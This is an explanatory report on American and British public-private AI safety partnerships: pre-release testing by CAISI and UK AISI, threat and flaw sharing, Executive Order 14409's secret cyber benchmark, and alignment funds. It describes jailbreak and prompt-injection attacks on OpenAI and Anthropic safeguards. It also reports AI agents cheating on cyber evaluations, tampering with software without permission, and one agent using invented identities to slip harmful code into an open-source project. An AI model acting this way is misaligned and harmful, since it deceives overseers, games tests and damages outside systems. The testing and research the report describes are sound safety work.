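# Public-private partnerships for AI safety research and threat sharing

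## What are these partnerships, and what does each side want from them?

In public-private partnerships for AI safety, governments and AI companies work together to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. Government staff test companies' models, sometimes before the public can use them. Agencies, companies and universities do research together. Companies and officials warn each other about attackers and the flaws they could exploit. Much of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The main arrangements are American and British. Most are voluntary, so companies take part because they expect to benefit.

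### Four kinds of arrangement

The simplest way to sort the arrangements is by what passes between the parties.

- Some give a government access to a company's models. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute NIST, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.
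- Others put research money or staff to common use. NIST (2023) called for members of a consortium to develop ways of evaluating AI systems, and a year later the Department of Commerce counted about 280 of them.
- Others carry threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking, how, and what signs the attack leaves, in a form that others can use to defend themselves. In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which leading US developers cooperate on safety and security, agreed to exchange information of this sort.
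- The rest carry reports of software flaws. In July 2026 the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse, meaning a body that collects such reports, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to those who can fix the flaws.

An agreement can belong to more than one kind. CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, covered both research and testing, as MeriTalk noted. Partnerships also differ in the flaws they deal with. Gold Eagle handles flaws in ordinary software, which AI models have become good at finding, while the Forum's members exchange information about weaknesses in the AI models themselves.

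### Sharing, reporting and response

People in the field often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) defines each term separately.

Information sharing is the continuous exchange of findings among developers, researchers and governments before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting begins with an event that meets a set definition, after which a company notifies an authority within a fixed period. The information usually travels one way, and a law or an order usually requires the report. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it while the incident is still going on. The company's own technical, legal and security teams do most of that work, though in serious cases they may bring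 in forensic consultants or government agencies.

Suppose a developer discovers a new jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Explaining the jailbreak to rival companies is information sharing. If a criminal later uses it to attack a hospital, and the law requires the developer to notify a regulator, the notice is an incident report. Closing the criminal's accounts and tightening the model's filters are incident response.

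The distinction between sharing and reporting matters because only sharing depends on trust. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies hold back when they fear that what they share will bring a penalty, help a competitor or expose them to a lawsuit. It therefore wants to keep the channels separate, so that sharing information does not accidentally create a legal duty to report. It would also leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels. If the law required companies to report every anomaly, regulators would have trouble finding the serious cases, and companies might stop volunteering the minor ones.

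This argument is reasonable, but the Forum is an interested party. Its members are among the companies that reporting laws would bind, and they benefit from narrow definitions of a reportable incident. The Forum cites the experience of industries such as aviation and nuclear energy, but gives no case from AI in which a reporting duty led companies to stop sharing voluntarily. Its preferred division also has a drawback, because a government learns of a near miss shared through a voluntary channel only if a company chooses to pass it on.

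### What each side has that the other lacks

Companies have the models, including unreleased versions, the records of how people use them, and the engineers who built them, so a government that wants to know what a new model can do has to ask the company. When the British government set up its testing institute, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and nobody outside could verify the results, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Two months earlier, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the government team that grew into the institute, had warned that without a neutral tester, companies would be "marking their own homework".

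To judge whether a model gives real help to someone building a weapon, a tester needs to know which facts that person would be missing, and governments classify many of those facts. The UK government concluded that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters. Governments also have legal powers that companies lack. A company that catches a foreign spy misusing its model can close the account, but it cannot arrest the spy or search a server. An agency that hears from banks, power companies and AI developers may recognise that one group of attackers is behind incidents that look unrelated to each victim.

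Governments can also act as go-betweens for rival firms, since competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what those firms tell each other. The UK government suggested that its institute could be a trusted intermediary.

The UK institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, and ministers hoped that better knowledge would lead to better rules. They also hoped for economic benefits, wanting the UK to become a global hub for safety research and expecting safer AI to be adopted faster. Companies want expert checks that they cannot carry out themselves, warning of attacks, and the public confidence that comes with outside testing. They also want to keep control of their products. The government got a closer look at their models, but the UK paper left that control with the companies, since the institute would not certify any system as safe or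 take responsibility for decisions to release one.

### Origins, from 1998 to 2023

In the United States, this history starts with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed in May 1998 to protect systems essential to the economy and government, such as power grids, banks and telephone networks. Private firms ran many of these systems, so the Clinton Administration (1998) proposed a partnership with them in a white paper on the directive. It preferred voluntary participation and would regulate only where the market had materially failed to protect the public.

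The directive led to the information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, a membership body through which firms in one sector exchange threat intelligence with each other and with government. The Clinton Administration left the design to industry but suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, as one model because of its close exchanges with people outside government. A centre would gather reports from firms, remove sensitive details, analyse the rest and send the results to industry and to a new warning centre at the FBI. It would have no part in regulation or law enforcement.

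The white paper described a single centre, but industries formed their own. The telecommunications centre dates from early 2000, according to NSTAC, the president's advisory committee on telecommunications. Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* (2001) reports that nineteen technology companies formed the fourth centre in January 2001, while members of Congress worked on a bill to make firms more comfortable with sharing. Five months later, the Congressional Research Service (2001) still listed the private sector's ability and willingness to share with government among the open issues. The Clinton Administration had anticipated this and ordered studies of legal liability, trade secrets and the effect of classification on useful warnings. AI companies and agencies now face the same difficulties. The sector centres still operate, and some carry news about AI. WaterISAC, for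 example, sent *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) to water utilities two days after the launch.

In July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary promises, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to let outside experts test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. They also agreed to work towards sharing information, with each other and with governments, about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Where the promises mentioned particular models, they covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, and the text contains no deadlines or penalties. Leading developers launched the Frontier Model Forum in the same month, with a mandate to build channels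 for sharing information, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

The Clinton Administration had hoped that partnership would make regulation unnecessary. In 2023, the White House described the companies' promises as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep those promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

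Public institutions followed within months. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, while hosting a summit on AI safety, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. The British institute's role was to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research and help companies, governments and researchers share information. The UK government said the institute was not a regulator. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI that June.

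The institutes copied the sector centres' voluntary approach, but they asked companies for information that is harder to share. A bank that reports a break-in to its sector centre is the victim of a crime. An AI developer may be a victim too, if someone steals its model, but the institutes also asked developers to disclose dangers in their own products, such as a model's ability to help design a pathogen.

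### How a flaw in a model differs from a flaw in software

Security researchers have a settled process for handling flaws in ordinary software, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and waits for a fix before going public. If the flaw affects several makers, a coordinator can bring them together, as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done since 1988 (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). The process works well when somebody can repair the flaw and the finder can work out who needs to know, but neither is certain with AI models.

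Programmers can often fix a software flaw with a small change to the code, but many of the best-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix, as Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. Their example is the adversarial image, a picture altered so that a computer misreads it. Researchers have studied such images for more than a decade and have made little progress in defending against them.

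*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection, an important weakness in language models, is so hard to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a box on a website, and the site's database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the database its instructions and the visitor's text separately. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that a language model will read. For example, a job applicant might put invisible text in a CV telling a recruiter's AI system to approve it. No equivalent fix exists, because a language model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and he advises designers to limit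 what a system can do after an attack succeeds.

Flaws in models differ from flaws in software only in degree. Some ordinary flaws are also hard to fix, and Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors. There is also disagreement about how hard model flaws are to deal with. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both may be right, since blocking known attacks leaves the underlying weakness in place. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it can no longer block even known attacks on the copies that other people hold.

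A flaw in one company's model may also work on its rivals' models. Models trained on similar data or built to a similar design tend to share weaknesses, as Ruth Appel explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*. A vendor that fixes its own model without telling other developers may therefore leave a dozen other models exposed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, reports that companies and agencies do not by default pass on the reports they receive, although eight of the 12 systems did some coordinating with other organisations. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher who wants to warn everyone affected may need a day or more to fill in all the forms.

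Reporting a flaw also carries risk, because a jailbreak is often just a piece of text that anyone who reads a full description can try. Software has a milder version of this problem, and software researchers commonly agree to keep quiet for a few months while the maker prepares a patch. When a flaw cannot be fully fixed, it is much less clear when they should disclose it. Sinha and colleagues expect AI flaws to need longer delays and coordination among more parties. According to its *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum plans to develop and share safety tools and resources that it considers too sensitive to release publicly. This caution may well be justified, but outsiders will find it hard to judge the worth of material they cannot see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the case for temporary secrecy but object to contracts that bind researchers indefinitely, which they think protect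 companies' reputations more than the public.

Specialists disagree about whether these differences call for new institutions. Some want separate centres for AI flaws, with their own rules. Sinha and colleagues would extend the existing system for software flaws, because attackers target the weakest part of a product, whether that is the model or the code around it. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, can already send reports to the platform that the CERT Coordination Center uses for software flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The Center's staff review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure to the affected developers.

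## What happens when a government tests a company's model before release?

In a pre-deployment evaluation, an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. American and British officials seldom publish the details. The fullest accounts come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which each described their work with CAISI and UK AISI in September 2025.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In May 2025 a team from UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The work covered ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its user and came out that July, and GPT-5, which followed in August.

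The two sides first had to agree on what access the testers would have. Testing the public version of a model mostly shows how well it refuses. To learn what the model could do for an attacker who got past the refusals, testers need a version that refuses less, so OpenAI supplied "helpful-only" variants with certain guardrails removed. It also let the team try unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and read both its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the team could probe the others separately, and it stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts.

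The team then looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. It reported each weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard, and the team attacked again. Staff from both sides met about once a week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, and others led it to enforce its policies differently or further train its classifiers, the programs that screen text for dangerous content. UK AISI also found settings that let harmful material pass in or out of the product unscreened, and OpenAI corrected them. OpenAI does not report how long these repairs took.

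UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of testing, its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. Those warnings would probably have got an ordinary attacker banned. The testers also had inside knowledge that a criminal would lack. Their success therefore shows that vulnerabilities remained, but it is weaker evidence of how easily an outsider would find them.

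In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on a different danger, that an attacker might turn ChatGPT Agent against its user. CAISI found two conventional software flaws. Its team first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker, but later bypassed those protections by adding an attack on the AI model, in which planted instructions take control of the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

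This is the clearest published example of a government test leading to a quick fix. CAISI used early access to learn how the product worked before release, but attacked it only after the public release.

The government tests of Anthropic's models centred on its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested several versions of the system before the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic supplied models with protection ranging from none to the full set, so testers could work out an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. They could also see the classifiers' scores for each message and tell whether a change had brought an attack closer to success.

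The institutes found several weaknesses, some before release and some after. For example, false statements in a message could mislead early classifiers, and coded or broken-up text could hide a harmful request. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of disguised text. It responded to one universal jailbreak by restructuring its safeguards, because patching that one attack would have left similar ones possible. The company gives no success rates or repair times, so its account is harder to assess than OpenAI's report on the two software flaws.

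Both accounts come from companies that have an interest in looking open and responsive, and the companies chose which findings to describe. Statements from the two institutes support the accounts but add no figures of their own. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI identified security issues in both companies' systems, and refers readers to the companies' posts for the improvements that followed. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same, and also confirms that its testers received non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

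### The American agreements

The American institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to "major new models" before and after release, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). NIST announced that the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also tested OpenAI's o1 and published a summary and a longer technical report, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records.

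The Trump administration kept the agreements but changed their terms. By 5 May 2026, when CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had renegotiated the older partnerships to match instructions from the commerce secretary and the president's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda. The stated purposes now include prompting voluntary product improvements and keeping the government informed about international competition in AI.

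By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced, unreleased models. The announcement does not list them or distinguish tests done before release from those done after. It reports that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other parts of government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

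By October 2026 the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most of its published work carries the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it the lead on unclassified evaluations and a focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center also works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests.

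The public now learns less about the results. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI still published some assessments that summer, but the 2026 assessments of particular models on NIST's list of CAISI's output all concern Chinese ones: DeepSeek V4 Pro, two versions of Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. American developers get CAISI's findings on their own models, but outsiders mostly see those models as points of comparison in reports about Chinese competitors.

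### How Britain's institute differs

UK AISI also depends on companies' cooperation. Its review of 2025 mentions memoranda of understanding between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with the institute. Such memoranda usually record intentions and are not legally enforceable. The institute also signed a research partnership with Google DeepMind in late 2025 and announced one with Microsoft on the same day CAISI did.

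UK AISI had started testing models before release by February 2024, and its technical team had more than 30 researchers by that May, according to its own updates. It studies a wider range of risks than CAISI does. Besides cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, it studies whether models persuade people of falsehoods, whether they would sabotage safety research, and whether companies' internal monitors would catch a misbehaving model. In November 2025 it described tests of how far several Claude models, including an unreleased version of Opus 4.5, act against their users' intentions.

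It also publishes more about named American models. In the spring of 2026 it released separate evaluations of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview did significantly better than earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks, and GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of those simulations. In September the institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampered without permission with software that others rely on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

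UK AISI published its most useful measure of safeguards in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests. The institute had tested more than 30 frontier models (MLex, 2025), and its testers had got past the safeguards of every one. Finding a universal jailbreak had once taken minutes but now took several hours, roughly 40 times as long, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). Protection also varied between companies. Needing several hours of expert work is a real obstacle for a casual attacker, but only a small one for a determined group. Because the report covers the industry as a whole, the 40-fold change doesn't show how much of the improvement came from government testing rather than the companies' own efforts.

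### What a published test looks like

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has some of the most detailed results of 2026. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model, by 27 July, which would let anyone run a copy. CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment on 23 July.

One of the two tests, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and the test records how far it gets. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

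The other test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable models finished in six and seven of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended network by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Real networks can be harder to attack, because the simulation had a deliberately built route to the goal, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

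The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do, so the gap between them and Kimi K3 reflects underlying ability, not what the public could get from each product. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their tests, and the estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

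In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI on a topic the government chose. The questions have both harmless and harmful uses, since the same procedure might make a medicine or a poison. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, with the best reaching about 67%. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could be dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected refusals to rise with the risk and fall with the benefit, but found no such pattern. These are Scale's own figures, and they measure knowledge on paper rather than the ability to make a chemical weapon.

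### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

A new American process now runs alongside CAISI's agreements. In May 2026 the administration was considering requiring the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments use them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The order President Trump signed on 2 June took a voluntary approach instead. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with testing.

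Section 3 gave officials 60 days to do two things. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share the lead. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations, and choose the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has passed that threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the military. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because the benchmark measures only cyber capability, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor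 at hacking would fall outside the definition, and any testing of it would depend on agreements like CAISI's.

The other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", selected organisations that get it early to strengthen their defences. The order counts the 30 days back from this limited release, although news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. If partners had the model for a month before its public release, government access would begin more than 30 days before that release. The framework is also meant to cover confidentiality, the company's intellectual property, and the risk that a government employee might leak or steal the model.

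The section ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. It also contains no instructions for what to do if the tests show that a model is dangerous.

Officials met the deadline. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The official did not immediately explain what measures the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Three people familiar with the discussions said that staff did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would see the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The AI Now Institute's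 *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participating companies.

Little has become public about the programme since. Late in August an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. The agency has a key role in the testing, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders therefore know that the process exists and which officials run it, but they have no published results to judge it by.

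The order also made the division of work inside the government less clear. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources, some officials thought it gave a new group a job that CAISI was already doing. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI argues for a stronger CAISI at the centre of federal testing, on the grounds that no state could fully match the federal government's expertise and access. OpenAI would benefit, since it wants a single national system instead of varying state rules. There is still a practical case for keeping CAISI involved, because it has done more than 40 evaluations and covers biology and chemistry.

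### Whether the tests are long and reliable enough

Thirty days is not long to examine a frontier model, and an earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90. Testing in 2025 suggests that time matters. UK AISI and OpenAI spent about three months on safeguards before the release of GPT-5. CAISI first dismissed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent as unexploitable, and found the attack only because it kept investigating. Computing power matters too, because a tight limit can make a model look weaker than it is. UK AISI has found that models solve harder tasks when they can use more of it.

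The institutes and companies answer this objection by making testing continuous. CAISI's agreements allow it to keep examining a model after release, and both OpenAI and Anthropic concluded that lasting collaboration finds more than a single evaluation does. Continuous testing works well for flaws in safeguards on a company's own servers, which the company can repair at any time, but badly for a model whose weights are public. A short test can also show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that one is safe. The Kimi K3 assessment was finished within a week of release and showed that the model could complete a simulated attack, but a month of testing without such a success would not prove that the model couldn't.

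More time would not remove every source of error. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut may score highly without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Evaluators now read records of what a model did as well as checking its score, and UK AISI has released software to help them.

Testing dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. In one set of UK AISI's cyber tests, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Seventeen of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project outside the test, and invented identities to win over the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and investigators found no harm outside the test.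 The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, a setup that does not resemble normal commercial use but is the sort that a thorough test of capability requires.

UK AISI disclosed the episode in August and changed its procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that American agencies led by CISA and the NSA published voluntary guidance in October on securing the closed environments where developers test models. The agencies also recommended independent testing. Tighter containment makes tests safer but can make them less realistic.

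### Whether a bad result can stop a release

Neither CAISI's agreements nor section 3 gives evaluators a veto. A company that receives a worrying report can repair the model, delay it or release it anyway. CAISI presents its work as a way to inform the government and encourage voluntary improvements. By that standard the results of 2025 are good, because the companies fixed flaws and Anthropic redesigned a whole system. But these were easy cases, since the companies gave up little to make the fixes and got better products. They don't show what a company would do if a test found a problem that would delay release by months while a rival was about to launch.

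A company can also refuse to let evaluators test a model, because a voluntary agreement does little to guarantee access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, Ticong reports, citing the *Financial Times*. Only selected American organisations could use that model, but the same had been true of Mythos 5, which UK AISI did test, so the restriction alone does not explain the change. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after the incident in UK AISI's tests, and this may have contributed to the decision. The British government said that it still worked closely with the company, but UK AISI lost its chance to find weaknesses before the launch.

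Section 3 contains no power to stop a release, but the American government has shown that it can restrict a model by other means. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the government restricted it because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity, and it did not lift the restrictions until 30 June, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 that month to about 20 government-approved organisations, at the government's request, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports. Companies that agree to a voluntary test know that officials have stronger tools.

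### The secret threshold

For this reason the new process may be less voluntary in practice than the order makes it. It is also hard to prepare for, because a developer outside the process cannot tell in advance whether its model will count as covered, or plan a launch accordingly. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when officials finished the framework, the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. By early September the secrecy had also led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, amid allegations that the framework could hide corruption, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The same secrecy makes these allegations hard to confirm or refute.

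There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A published list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA would help attackers, and it could end up in models' training data. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so a government needs some that no model has seen. These reasons are much weaker for the rules on who may take part, how long each stage lasts, what a developer receives afterwards, and how it can challenge a decision, because publishing those rules would give attackers very little.

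The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, makes the related criticism that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, and nobody outside can catch mistakes. Liu proposes that research centres which already do secret work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should act as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers because their contracts restrict outside work. The extra step would take up part of a window that is only 30 days long, but Liu thinks the delay would be manageable because the centres already have the staff and secure buildings. The centres depend on Defense Department funding, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

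## How do governments and companies do safety research together?

Besides testing models one at a time before deployment, governments and companies work together on research that could make many models safer. Some jointly fund outside researchers. Sometimes one company works with one agency because the agency has secret information the company needs. The broadest arrangement is a consortium, in which hundreds of organisations sign up to work on shared problems.

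### A pooled fund: the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. The fund began with more than £15 million. OpenAI, Microsoft and several other backers joined in February 2026 and brought the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

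OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total. According to the UK government, Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits so that academics could run experiments too large for their usual budgets. Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers, but the institute's announcement includes no figure for either. The other funders include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, two British public research funders and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. Because the announcement does not break down the total, outsiders cannot tell how much of it is public money.

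The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes how the fund picks projects. Applicants first sent an outline, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. Reviewers judged whether the work was relevant, feasible, original and practically useful, and whether the team could do it. Applicants who passed had four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor's help. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the final versions.

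Companies that help fund grants can influence which applications are chosen, since each funder may review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. The guidance does not cover disagreements between funders, so it is unclear how much influence a company had over any particular grant.

The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and paid for 60, which came from eight countries, according to the UK government. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first results. That is very little time to compare 800 proposals from fields as different as economics and learning theory, although the reviewers may have taken longer than planned.

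UK AISI describes three of the winning projects:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive people or pursue hidden aims.
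- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. One of their questions is how a system's behaviour changes when its designers make it forget things on purpose, which they cannot do with a person.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. An ordinary optimiser can produce a good model, but researchers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions it will reach. The Stanford team's method follows a known probability distribution, and the team will test whether this helps developers steer training towards safer results.

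Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board, which guides its research focus, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so his advisory role does not show that he influenced LawZero's grant. But the grant announcement does not mention the overlap or explain how the institute handled it.

It is too early to judge the fund by its results. Projects last a year by default and can run for two, so most of those announced in February 2026 were not due to finish until around the end of the year or later. Researchers are paid monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones, and must submit a final report. Payment in arrears protects the funders if work isn't done, but it is harder on a small team without savings than on a large university.

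The fund's future is uncertain. In February the UK AI Security Institute promised to open a second round that summer. It later announced on its web page, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants would follow. The page gives no reason for the change, but the first round may have used up the money, since the page lists more than £27 million in first-round awards and the total available in February was £27 million.

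### The industry's own fund

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is older and smaller, and its listed funders include no government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed it in late 2023 with several philanthropic funders, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Together they committed more than $10 million.

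The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, originally ran the fund. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the grants itself since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. A body whose members develop frontier models therefore now runs a programme for independent research on those models. The Alignment Project also takes money from developers, but a government institute runs it.

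The Frontier Model Forum chose its second group of grantees from more than 100 proposals and named them in December 2025, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It plans to spend the fund's remaining money on narrow projects that deal with urgent obstacles to safety research.

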